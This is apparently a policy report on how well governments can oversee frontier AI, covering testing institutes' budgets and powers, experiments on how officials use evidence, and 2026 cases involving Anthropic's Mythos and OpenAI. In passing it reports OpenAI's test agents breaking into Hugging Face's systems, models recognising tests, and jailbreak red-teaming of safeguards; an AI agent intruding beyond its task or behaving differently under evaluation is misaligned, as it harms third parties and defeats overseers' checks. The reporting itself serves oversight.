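A developer's confidential report is of little use to a government with no staff able to question it. State capacity is the staff, money, skills, equipment and legal authority a government can bring to a task. CAISI in the United States, UK AISI and the EU AI Office differ widely in capacity, and CAISI is one of the weakest even though the United States has the most frontier developers.

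The British figures in the table come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs UK AISI. DSIT (2025) set out the budget, and DSIT (2026) reported on staff and testing. The European staff numbers come from a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The American testing record comes from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026 by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

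| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in fiscal 2026 | £60 million (about $80 million), before an increase announced in October 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, before an expansion in July 2026 |
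| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, fine developers and bar them from the EU market |
| Access to models | Voluntary; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | Voluntary; more than 30 models tested | Compulsory where necessary since August 2026, for models the AI Act covers |

The two testing records use different units, since one model can go through several evaluations, so they don't show which institute has done more.

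The EU AI Office has much stronger powers than the other two but has had them only since August. Before then, Europeans also depended on developers' goodwill, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait for Anthropic to offer it access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Most people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. The unit has 40 people, which may be large enough. If it had to oversee all 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, it would have three or four people for each.

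The Commission announced another 38 staff for the AI Office on 31 July. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that they would monitor companies ranging from new firms to giants such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The Commission may interview a developer's employees during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June for two-year terms. They advise on how to evaluate models and which ones pose systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can request information and formally alert the office to a possible systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. At least 80 percent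 of its members must come from the EU and nearby associated countries, so at most 12 can come from elsewhere, including the United States, where most leading developers are based.

### Two figures for one American budget

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* put the budget at $15 million and the amount needed at $84 million. Axios took both of its figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank whose own account explains the difference.

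Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brought its 2026 funding to as much as about $15 million. The loan period ended with the fiscal year on 30 September, so by November $10 million was probably the better estimate of its annual budget.

The loan is also why estimates of the gap with Britain vary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times as much money. Britain's £66 million for 2025/26 was about $89 million, almost six times $15 million. Its £60 million for the current year is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million.

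In October, the British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the money is spread over the three financial years from 2027 to 2030, the institute's yearly budget will rise to about £100 million.

The $84 million estimate comes from IFP, which wants CAISSI to grow. IFP listed the tasks that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the centre, then estimated the staff, computing and contracts each would need. The total is close to UK AISI's budget, but this isn't independent confirmation, because IFP checked its numbers against the British institute's staffing. IFP also estimated that a limited version of CAISSI, which would run basic tests and skip many of the secondary tasks, would cost $26 million, more than twice CAISSI's appropriation.

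The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, in a budget it prepared before Mythos appeared. A House bill would authorise $20 million, the most its sponsors could propose under a procedural rule. Trahan and Obernolte's draft bill included $100 million. These sums are tiny for the federal government. IFP points out that $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Congress and successive administrations have chosen not to spend more on CAISI, since slow procedures or a lack of money can hardly explain such a small budget.

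### Pay and recruitment

IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits and other costs bring the total to about $350,000 per employee. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computers or outside contracts. IFP thinks senior researchers would need higher salaries than the ordinary scale allows, which the government can offer under special hiring rules.

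Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI and law programme at the University of Texas, told Axios that less than 1 percent of people with AI PhDs go into government. However, a testing centre needs only dozens of specialists, and many good AI engineers have no doctorate. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

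Legislators have less help. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it defunded the office in 1995. Johannes Bauer, a former chief economist of the Federal Communications Commission, argued at a panel for a similar body for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

CAISI lost its best-known recruit of 2026 for reasons other than pay. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to run it.

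### CAISSI in 2026

Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported in April that the Commerce Department had chosen Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being hired. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to Transformer, the White House removed him, partly because it was hostile toward Anthropic.

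Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter to the department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. Arvind Raman became acting director while remaining head of NIST. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

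The centre was also becoming less open. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified settings. Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on models they supply for such tests, so that testers can see what the models can do. Later that month, details of the agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, as ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported.

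On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Within about a week, officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised Wall Street Journal reporting, connected the instruction to fears that criminals or terrorists could misuse advanced models. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

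Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a published letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

CAISSI still publishes research, although the Associated Press said it had stopped. NIST lists several publications from after June, including assessments of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, a test of a Chinese model run jointly with UK AISI, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training. The reports no longer published are mainly those on leading American models. Khanna says the centre has also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

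CAISSI got its current name in the autumn, after Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order and the new task force.

Around the same time, the administration asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think the centre will gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

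CAISSI's earlier weakness gives some support to the second reading. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models before the government restricted them in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. According to the October report that Reuters relayed, a White House official also gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason for moving three senior CAISSI officials.

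Critics can point out that the three officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. There is also a limit to how much influence an adviser can have inside the White House while staying independent of it, because if the adviser's reports stay private, the White House can overrule them without anyone outside knowing. A larger budget would support the optimistic reading, as would a published report that embarrassed an American developer.

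UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has closer links with the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none that CAISSI found. CAISSI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish.

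### Why outside researchers can't easily check

Universities and nonprofits could make up for some of what governments lack, but testing a frontier model has become expensive. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. A model working as an agent can use huge numbers of tokens on one long task, and testers have to repeat the task because results vary. They also have to run the model with different supporting software, which can greatly change its score. IFP adds that someone must also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or the question was flawed.

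METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Frazier, the investigators worked unpaid and used $400,000 in credits supplied by OpenAI. He calls the result a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to tokens and chips can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. The investigators also lacked some relevant files and could not determine how far the intrusion had reached into OpenAI's own systems.

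Public computing programmes reach many researchers but can't give each of them $400,000. The main American programme has supported more than 600 research teams, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Giving 600 teams that amount would cost $240 million, 24 times CAISI's appropriation.

Some checks would remain out of reach. If a developer reported that a change in training made its model more honest, an outsider would have to pay for two training runs, one with the change and one without, to test the claim properly. When researchers try to measure dangerous abilities, the public version of a model may refuse to help, and the developer may suspend their accounts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wants the law to protect legitimate testers from suspension and lawsuits.

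A well-connected government institute can avoid several of these obstacles without a huge computing budget. IFP's $84 million plan implies spending only about $6 million a year on computing. Most of the money would pay for staff.

### UK AISI's test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December, UK AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers had not deliberately left a way in and the network had been through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

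UK AISI also tested two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same network, and announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved it too. Using the same network lets officials compare each generation of models with the last.

The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, or how the models would have done without the error. But officials need to know what a model can do if its safeguards fail or someone steals it, and they would have learned much less about that from a test of the public version.

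In response to the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

UK AISI designed its own test and learned something that was not in any system card, which is good evidence that governments can do more than repeat what developers tell them. Testing with the safeguards off would have been very difficult without OpenAI's cooperation, so at least some access continued or resumed despite the September reports that OpenAI would withhold new models from the institute.

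OpenAI had already announced three months earlier that Astra met its "Critical" level for hacking, and the British test supported that judgement. UK AISI's experts could measure the new ability accurately, but they had expected their network to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### What governments know that companies don't

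Assessing how dangerous a model is can require secrets that governments hold. If a model gives a detailed answer about building a nuclear weapon, its developer can see that the answer sounds plausible, but judging whether it would work may take classified knowledge of weapon design. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, therefore evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET also describes work by CAISI and the national laboratories on chemical and biological tests that use classified data.

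Intelligence agencies may know things that an AI developer's security team doesn't, such as which government is behind an attempted intrusion, what it has stolen elsewhere and what it wants next. CSET argues that officials should share more of this information with companies, because China could quickly adapt a stolen American model to its own purposes. Companies also have useful information, because they see attempts to misuse their models. Microsoft and OpenAI already work together to monitor attackers.

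Secrecy limits how useful this knowledge is. An agency may be unable to warn a developer without exposing a source, and the people who know most about a weapon may be unable to discuss it with the officials writing rules for AI. A small civilian centre such as CAISI can help by running tests with staff who hold security clearances and sharing the conclusions without the secrets behind them. NIST says experts from across government already take part in its evaluations.

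Companies usually know more about their models than the government does, but the June executive order could reverse this. It lets the NSA's director decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers. If the NSA found that a model could break into a type of system that only the government uses, officials might know about this dangerous ability before the developer did.

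## Experiments and interviews with officials

Even a good government test changes little if the officials who receive the result don't read it or see no reason to act on it. Researchers have studied how officials respond to information by running experiments on them and interviewing them. Hardly any of this work concerns frontier models. The main experiment on AI policy predates ChatGPT, and the best experiments on how officials use evidence are about taxes and schools.

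### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Every message invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December. Some messages also told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control messages added only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

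An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control messages, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent. Despite this gap, Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective. The ethical version did as well as the economic one among both Republicans and Democrats.

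These are relative increases, so their practical importance depends on how many offices engaged with the control messages. Neither the study's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's summary for a London School of Economics blog includes that number. The table shows what the increases would mean at three invented base rates if each type of message went to 2,400 offices.

| Engagement with control message | Control offices engaged | Extra offices with expert information | Extra offices with stories |
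|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 percent | 120 | 34 | 41 |
| 20 percent | 480 | 134 | 163 |

Politicians' interest in unsolicited emails varies a lot. Only about 2 percent of state legislators answered a follow-up survey on AI. For *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed party candidates about four weeks before an election, and about a quarter clicked through to a specially written report on schools or climate change, though clicking a link takes less effort than answering a survey.

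A click is also weak evidence that the information had any effect. An aide may have opened the page and closed it again, and a legislator who read every word may still not have changed their mind or vote. The experiment tested how to attract attention to information, which has to happen before anyone can learn from it.

The finding about stories may not generalise either. PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, a summary of Senninger and Seeberg's study, reports that statistics and public opinion drew more interest than news stories. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on drug policy, in which senders got more clicks by telling their own story. Telling someone else's story didn't help and sometimes did harm.

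Schiff and Schiff also found that offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more. Some American legislatures meet for only a month a year. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were also more responsive. The study did not randomly assign these conditions, so they may not be the cause, but the first finding is what one would expect if legislators lacked the time or staff to follow up on an offer of help.

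The percentages themselves probably don't apply to 2026. In 2021 an email about AI could be the first an office had received on the subject. Legislators now hear about AI constantly, so another fact sheet competes with everything else they receive.

### When information changes a decision

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested whether briefing legislators on a bill affects the positions they take on it. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefing about 75 legislators in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators briefed on a bill with those of colleagues who weren't. Zelizer concluded that a lack of information holds legislators back from taking positions, and that staff can supply the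 missing information.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, went further and measured what governments did. At a convention in late 2016, they invited 881 of the 1,818 Brazilian mayors in their study, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained that such letters work. In Peru, a simple reminder had raised tax compliance by 10 percent. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent attended.

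Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, because mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on tax collection. The difference was roughly 4 points. They then adjusted for the share of invited mayors who attended, which was less than two in five. The adjusted estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

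The experiment is still the best evidence that telling officials about research can change policy. The session also made beliefs about the letters more accurate, including among tax officials who had not attended. The research was already public, but most of the mayors evidently hadn't found it. AI disclosure laws may run into the same problem, because a safety framework on a company's website may have no effect on legislators until someone brings it to them and explains it.

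However, reminder letters were an easy case because they were cheap and uncontroversial, brought in money the mayors wanted, and needed little more than the mayor's approval. Hjort and colleagues accept that officials may respond less when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. They also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well.

A law on frontier models has powerful opponents and needs a majority, and no trials show that it works. The result probably applies better to small administrative changes, such as persuading agencies to adopt a ready-made form for AI incidents or a secure way to share test results.

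### How officials weigh evidence

In another experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed 764 Brazilian officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results of a study, and on average they moved their estimates toward its findings. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

A rational reader should move further toward a precise result than toward an uncertain one. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use the standard formula for this:

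new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Here k is the variance of the reader's old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 4 points. If the study's variance is also 1, k is 0.5 and the official should expect 3 points. If the study's variance is 4, k is 0.2 and the official should expect only 2.4 points.

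Vivalt and Coville tested whether people do this. They asked participants to spread probabilities over the possible effects of a school programme, then showed them hypothetical results 2 points above or below their average guess. Some saw narrow confidence intervals, some wide ones and some none. Participants then gave their probabilities again.

They changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad, and paid too little attention to the confidence intervals. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the formula implies, with a range 31 percent too narrow.

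Only 21 percent of the 400 participants were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level staff. The rest were researchers and aid agency staff. Policymakers showed no more bias than researchers when they read new results, but they started with higher expectations and more certainty, despite knowing less about the programmes.

The neglect of uncertainty is a more reliable finding than the preference for good news, because Hjort and colleagues saw similar neglect. The Brazilian officials gave a large Colombian study 1.8 times as much weight as a small Jamaican one, relative to their own prior beliefs, although the sample sizes justified a ratio of nearly 11. The officials showed no clear preference for good news.

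This matters for AI because evaluators often publish a single memorable number that is very uncertain. An official who remembers METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 but not the wide interval around it will think the estimate is more certain than it is. Vivalt and Coville found that participants judged precision better when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. A testing institute could apply this by stating how many tasks or attempts a result is based on. That would help less with a model that recognises tests, because running more attempts would not make the results less misleading.

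The effect of the preference for good news is harder to predict for AI. An official hoping for economic growth might discount an alarming test result, while one campaigning for regulation might welcome it. No experiment appears to have tested this.

*Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* is more pessimistic about officials than Hjort and colleagues are. It describes an emerging consensus that policymakers hate to change their beliefs and reason in ways that justify their earlier choices. The Brazilian mayors are a partial counterexample, but probably few of them had a strong public position on reminder letters. Many American politicians have already taken sides on AI. President Trump has called its safety risks a hoax, and a 45-minute session would not be enough to change his mind.

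Officials also care about who is advising them. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, by Vivalt, Coville and Kc, policymakers chose between hypothetical programmes and were willing to accept a 5-point smaller effect on enrolment if a local expert recommended the programme. If AI policy works the same way, a small government with no specialists of its own may give a lot of weight to whichever adviser it knows, who could work for an AI developer.

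### What state legislators said about AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) followed up the email experiment with a survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They wrote to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, none of them in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

Sixty-five percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Ninety-six percent wanted AI to be carefully managed. The true level of concern was probably lower, because offices that answer a survey about AI are likely to care about it more than most. The questionnaire also introduced AI with examples such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, so respondents weren't giving an opinion on frontier models.

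Legislators agreed much less on what to do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats supported formal regulation, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support legislation to give government more AI expertise. Some legislators therefore wanted AI managed carefully but did not support giving government the expertise that would require.

The parties also differed on whose advice to take. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average out of seven groups.

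Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state AI laws passed, including two in Colorado. In 2021 the state's legislators split along party lines over a bill on insurers' use of AI, after hearings with no academic witnesses. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes. The academics may have helped win those votes, but businesses also opposed the second bill far less. Ten insurance associations had testified against the first bill or asked for radical changes, while only two witnesses opposed the second.

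In the questionnaire, legislators could rank what would help them deal with AI. The options were expert information, contacts with other legislators and organisations, and examples of AI's effects. More time and more staff were not among them, and the article doesn't report the legislators' answers.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a broad sample of officials similar questions about frontier models. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives one campaign group's impressions, including that a growing number of parliamentarians began to speak openly about superintelligence after repeated meetings. But ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited, and it had no comparison group. Some of these politicians might have spoken up anyway, given how much AI was in the news.

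### What people say in interviews

Interviews can reveal motives that people wouldn't report in a survey. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. Fifteen described companies shaping the agenda, and nine described them managing the information that reaches officials. These counts reflect which kinds of influence the experts had noticed or feared, but they don't measure how often each kind changed a decision.

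Jacobson and colleagues say that lobbying by AI developers in the states was scattered at first but has grown more coordinated and sophisticated.

For *Governance at a Crossroads* (2025), Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues interviewed technology executives, members of Congress and congressional staff, and analysed 150 AI bills. They identified emerging areas of agreement between companies and legislators, and proposed that the two work together to set standards. Carvão is a former IBM executive, which may have helped with access to industry and may also have affected which questions seemed important. Such agreement is hard to interpret because legislators may have been persuaded by good arguments or may have absorbed the industry's outlook, and they would sound the same in an interview either way.

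Expert opinion on enforcing the EU's AI Act is even less informative so far, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Before that, experts could only predict how enforcement would go.

The most recent interviews are by the New York Times, which spoke to more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts for an article published on 27 September 2026 (summarised in the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh 2026). The Times concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. It attributed the gap to limited technical knowledge and to three causes other than a lack of information: national politics, divisions between countries, and a reluctance to fall behind in a race for economic and military power.

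Events in Congress support that reading. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI. The break-in was public, but he could not get enough interest from colleagues. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee expected no vote on AI legislation until the following year.

According to Parekh, European commissioners in Brussels were worried about safety but asked whether tougher rules would hurt Europe too much if other countries didn't follow, and they had not reached a conclusion. A British member of Parliament told the Times that governments think in years, not weeks or months.

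Journalists choose whom to interview, and people who study AI policy may be especially likely to think governments are doing too little. Politicians also find it less embarrassing to say that AI is complicated than to admit to worrying about campaign donors, so if anything they would overstate the shortage of knowledge and understate the political obstacles. Anyone can check the record of stalled bills, which makes it better evidence than people's accounts of their motives.

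### Information, time or reasons to act

Legislators seem slow to act on frontier AI mainly because they have little incentive to. The Brazilian mayors already wanted more tax revenue, so they needed only a method. Members of Congress have had draft bills and a public incident to respond to, and still have not voted. A member who supports strict rules has to fight the industry and may be blamed for helping China, while the benefit is preventing a disaster that might never have happened anyway.

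Voters could give politicians a reason to act, but telling politicians what voters think doesn't always increase their interest. Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) invited local politicians in six Western countries to a webinar on climate policy and included data on local opinion in some of the invitations. The data did not raise interest overall. Among American politicians who received it, however, interest and willingness to make commitments rose with constituents' support for climate action. If AI is similar, American legislators might respond to polls of their districts, but only where voters want regulation.

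Lack of time comes second among the obstacles, at least in state legislatures with short sessions and few staff. It is hard to separate from lack of motive, because party leaders find time for the bills they care about. Lack of motive can also leave officials uninformed. Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019) describes a study in Ethiopia in which officials made significantly fewer errors once they had an incentive to gather evidence before deciding, so at least some of their ignorance came from having had little reason to look.

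For officials who test models or enforce rules, acting on AI risks is already their job, but only developers have some of the facts they need, such as what an internal model can do. Their main shortage is probably information, along with the money and staff to use it. Better disclosure is therefore likely to help the EU AI Office more than it changes votes in Congress.

This ranking is a judgement from indirect evidence, since no experiment has compared the three shortages for AI policy. To test it, researchers could randomly offer some legislative offices a briefing on frontier models, others a lawyer to draft a bill, and others a poll of their district, then count how many in each group sponsor legislation. If the briefing produced the most sponsors, information would matter more to legislators than the events of 2026 suggest.

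## Two cases from 2026: the Mythos release and the OpenAI incidents

Enough is public about two of those events to establish roughly who knew what, when, and who could act. In one, Anthropic kept a model with unusual hacking ability off the market, and about two months later the US government made the company switch off the model's successors. In the other, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI was slow to notice.

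### Mythos and the models after it

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | What federal officials had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Withhold Mythos Preview and choose who gets it | Anthropic | Anthropic's own briefings; agencies were still arranging access late in the month |
| 2 June | Set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models | President Trump | Company briefings and CAISI's tests |
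| 9 June | Launch Fable 5 | Anthropic | Weeks of joint testing of its safeguards |
| 12 June | Bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | A weakness that Amazon had reported |
| By July | Release GPT-5.6 widely | OpenAI, after talks with officials | Those talks |

Mythos Preview could reportedly find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it widely and gave it to selected organisations, including providers of critical infrastructure, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic committed $100 million to this programme, called Project Glasswing.

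Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* accepts that Anthropic's choices looked reasonable but objects that they were left to the company. No regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back. The EU's rules were binding but not yet enforceable, and they did not specify how far a developer had to reduce a risk. Anthropic's control over the model was also imperfect. Reports soon emerged that unauthorised users had gained access to it.

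The danger may have been smaller than it first seemed. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had to decide before that review existed, and a government regulator would have had to as well.

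What US agencies knew before April is much less clear. They may have learned something through the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had had an agreement with Anthropic since 2024. But Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported on 28 April that the two companies were still working with federal agencies to give them access to the newest cyber models. The companies had given House committee staff separate classified briefings the previous Thursday, after Anthropic's announcement. No public account appears to show that any official knew about Mythos's abilities before April, though some may have been told in confidence.

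The administration changed course quickly after that. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the administration's growing interest in testing as a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. The executive order of 2 June set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities and gave officials until 1 August to produce a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models.

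### The June export control directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with stronger safeguards, a week after the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had worked with the company's staff in the preceding weeks, together spending thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

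Axios reports that Amazon prompted the order by flagging a jailbreak. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic was ordered to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls.

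Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reason. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have had classified reasons to worry. Since the government did not publish its evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had caught a real danger or overreacted to a routine finding.

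In this case the government knew why it had acted and the developer had to guess, which partly reversed the usual information asymmetry. A disclosure law would not have fixed that. According to Axios, officials and companies had never agreed on how severe a jailbreak must be to justify intervention, and one source thought a shared standard might have made the export controls unnecessary.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It objected that this order met none of those conditions. It also warned that if the government recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

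The directive weakens Just Security's claim that no government could have stopped Anthropic if it had chosen to release Mythos in April, because the Commerce Department presumably had the same legal power then as in June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, so Anthropic may not have expected it.

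But export controls are an awkward way to recall a product. The June order covered only foreigners, but it stopped all use because Anthropic could not reliably exclude them. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans, so the same power might not take the next model off the market. Export controls would also do little about a model whose weights the public had already downloaded.

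Officials eased the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations, and Anthropic restored some access.

### The GPT-5.6 talks and the secret framework

OpenAI negotiated with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 widely, though no law required it to. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, while Axios describes both companies' latest models as getting "nods" from the government. Both descriptions could be accurate. OpenAI had watched a rival lose its newest models overnight, so it had good reason to wait until officials raised no objection, even if nobody was formally responsible for giving permission.

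Sam Altman called the talks "very productive" and said that OpenAI would learn from its first time through them. Axios, however, describes negotiations with many agencies, which were sometimes at odds. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion". Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, thought the administration was now doing the right thing but said that the country should never have got into this position.

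The voluntary framework might have replaced this improvisation with a settled procedure. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials in Washington the next day to review the framework. They agreed to the arrangement, but smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy, according to another Fortune report (2026).

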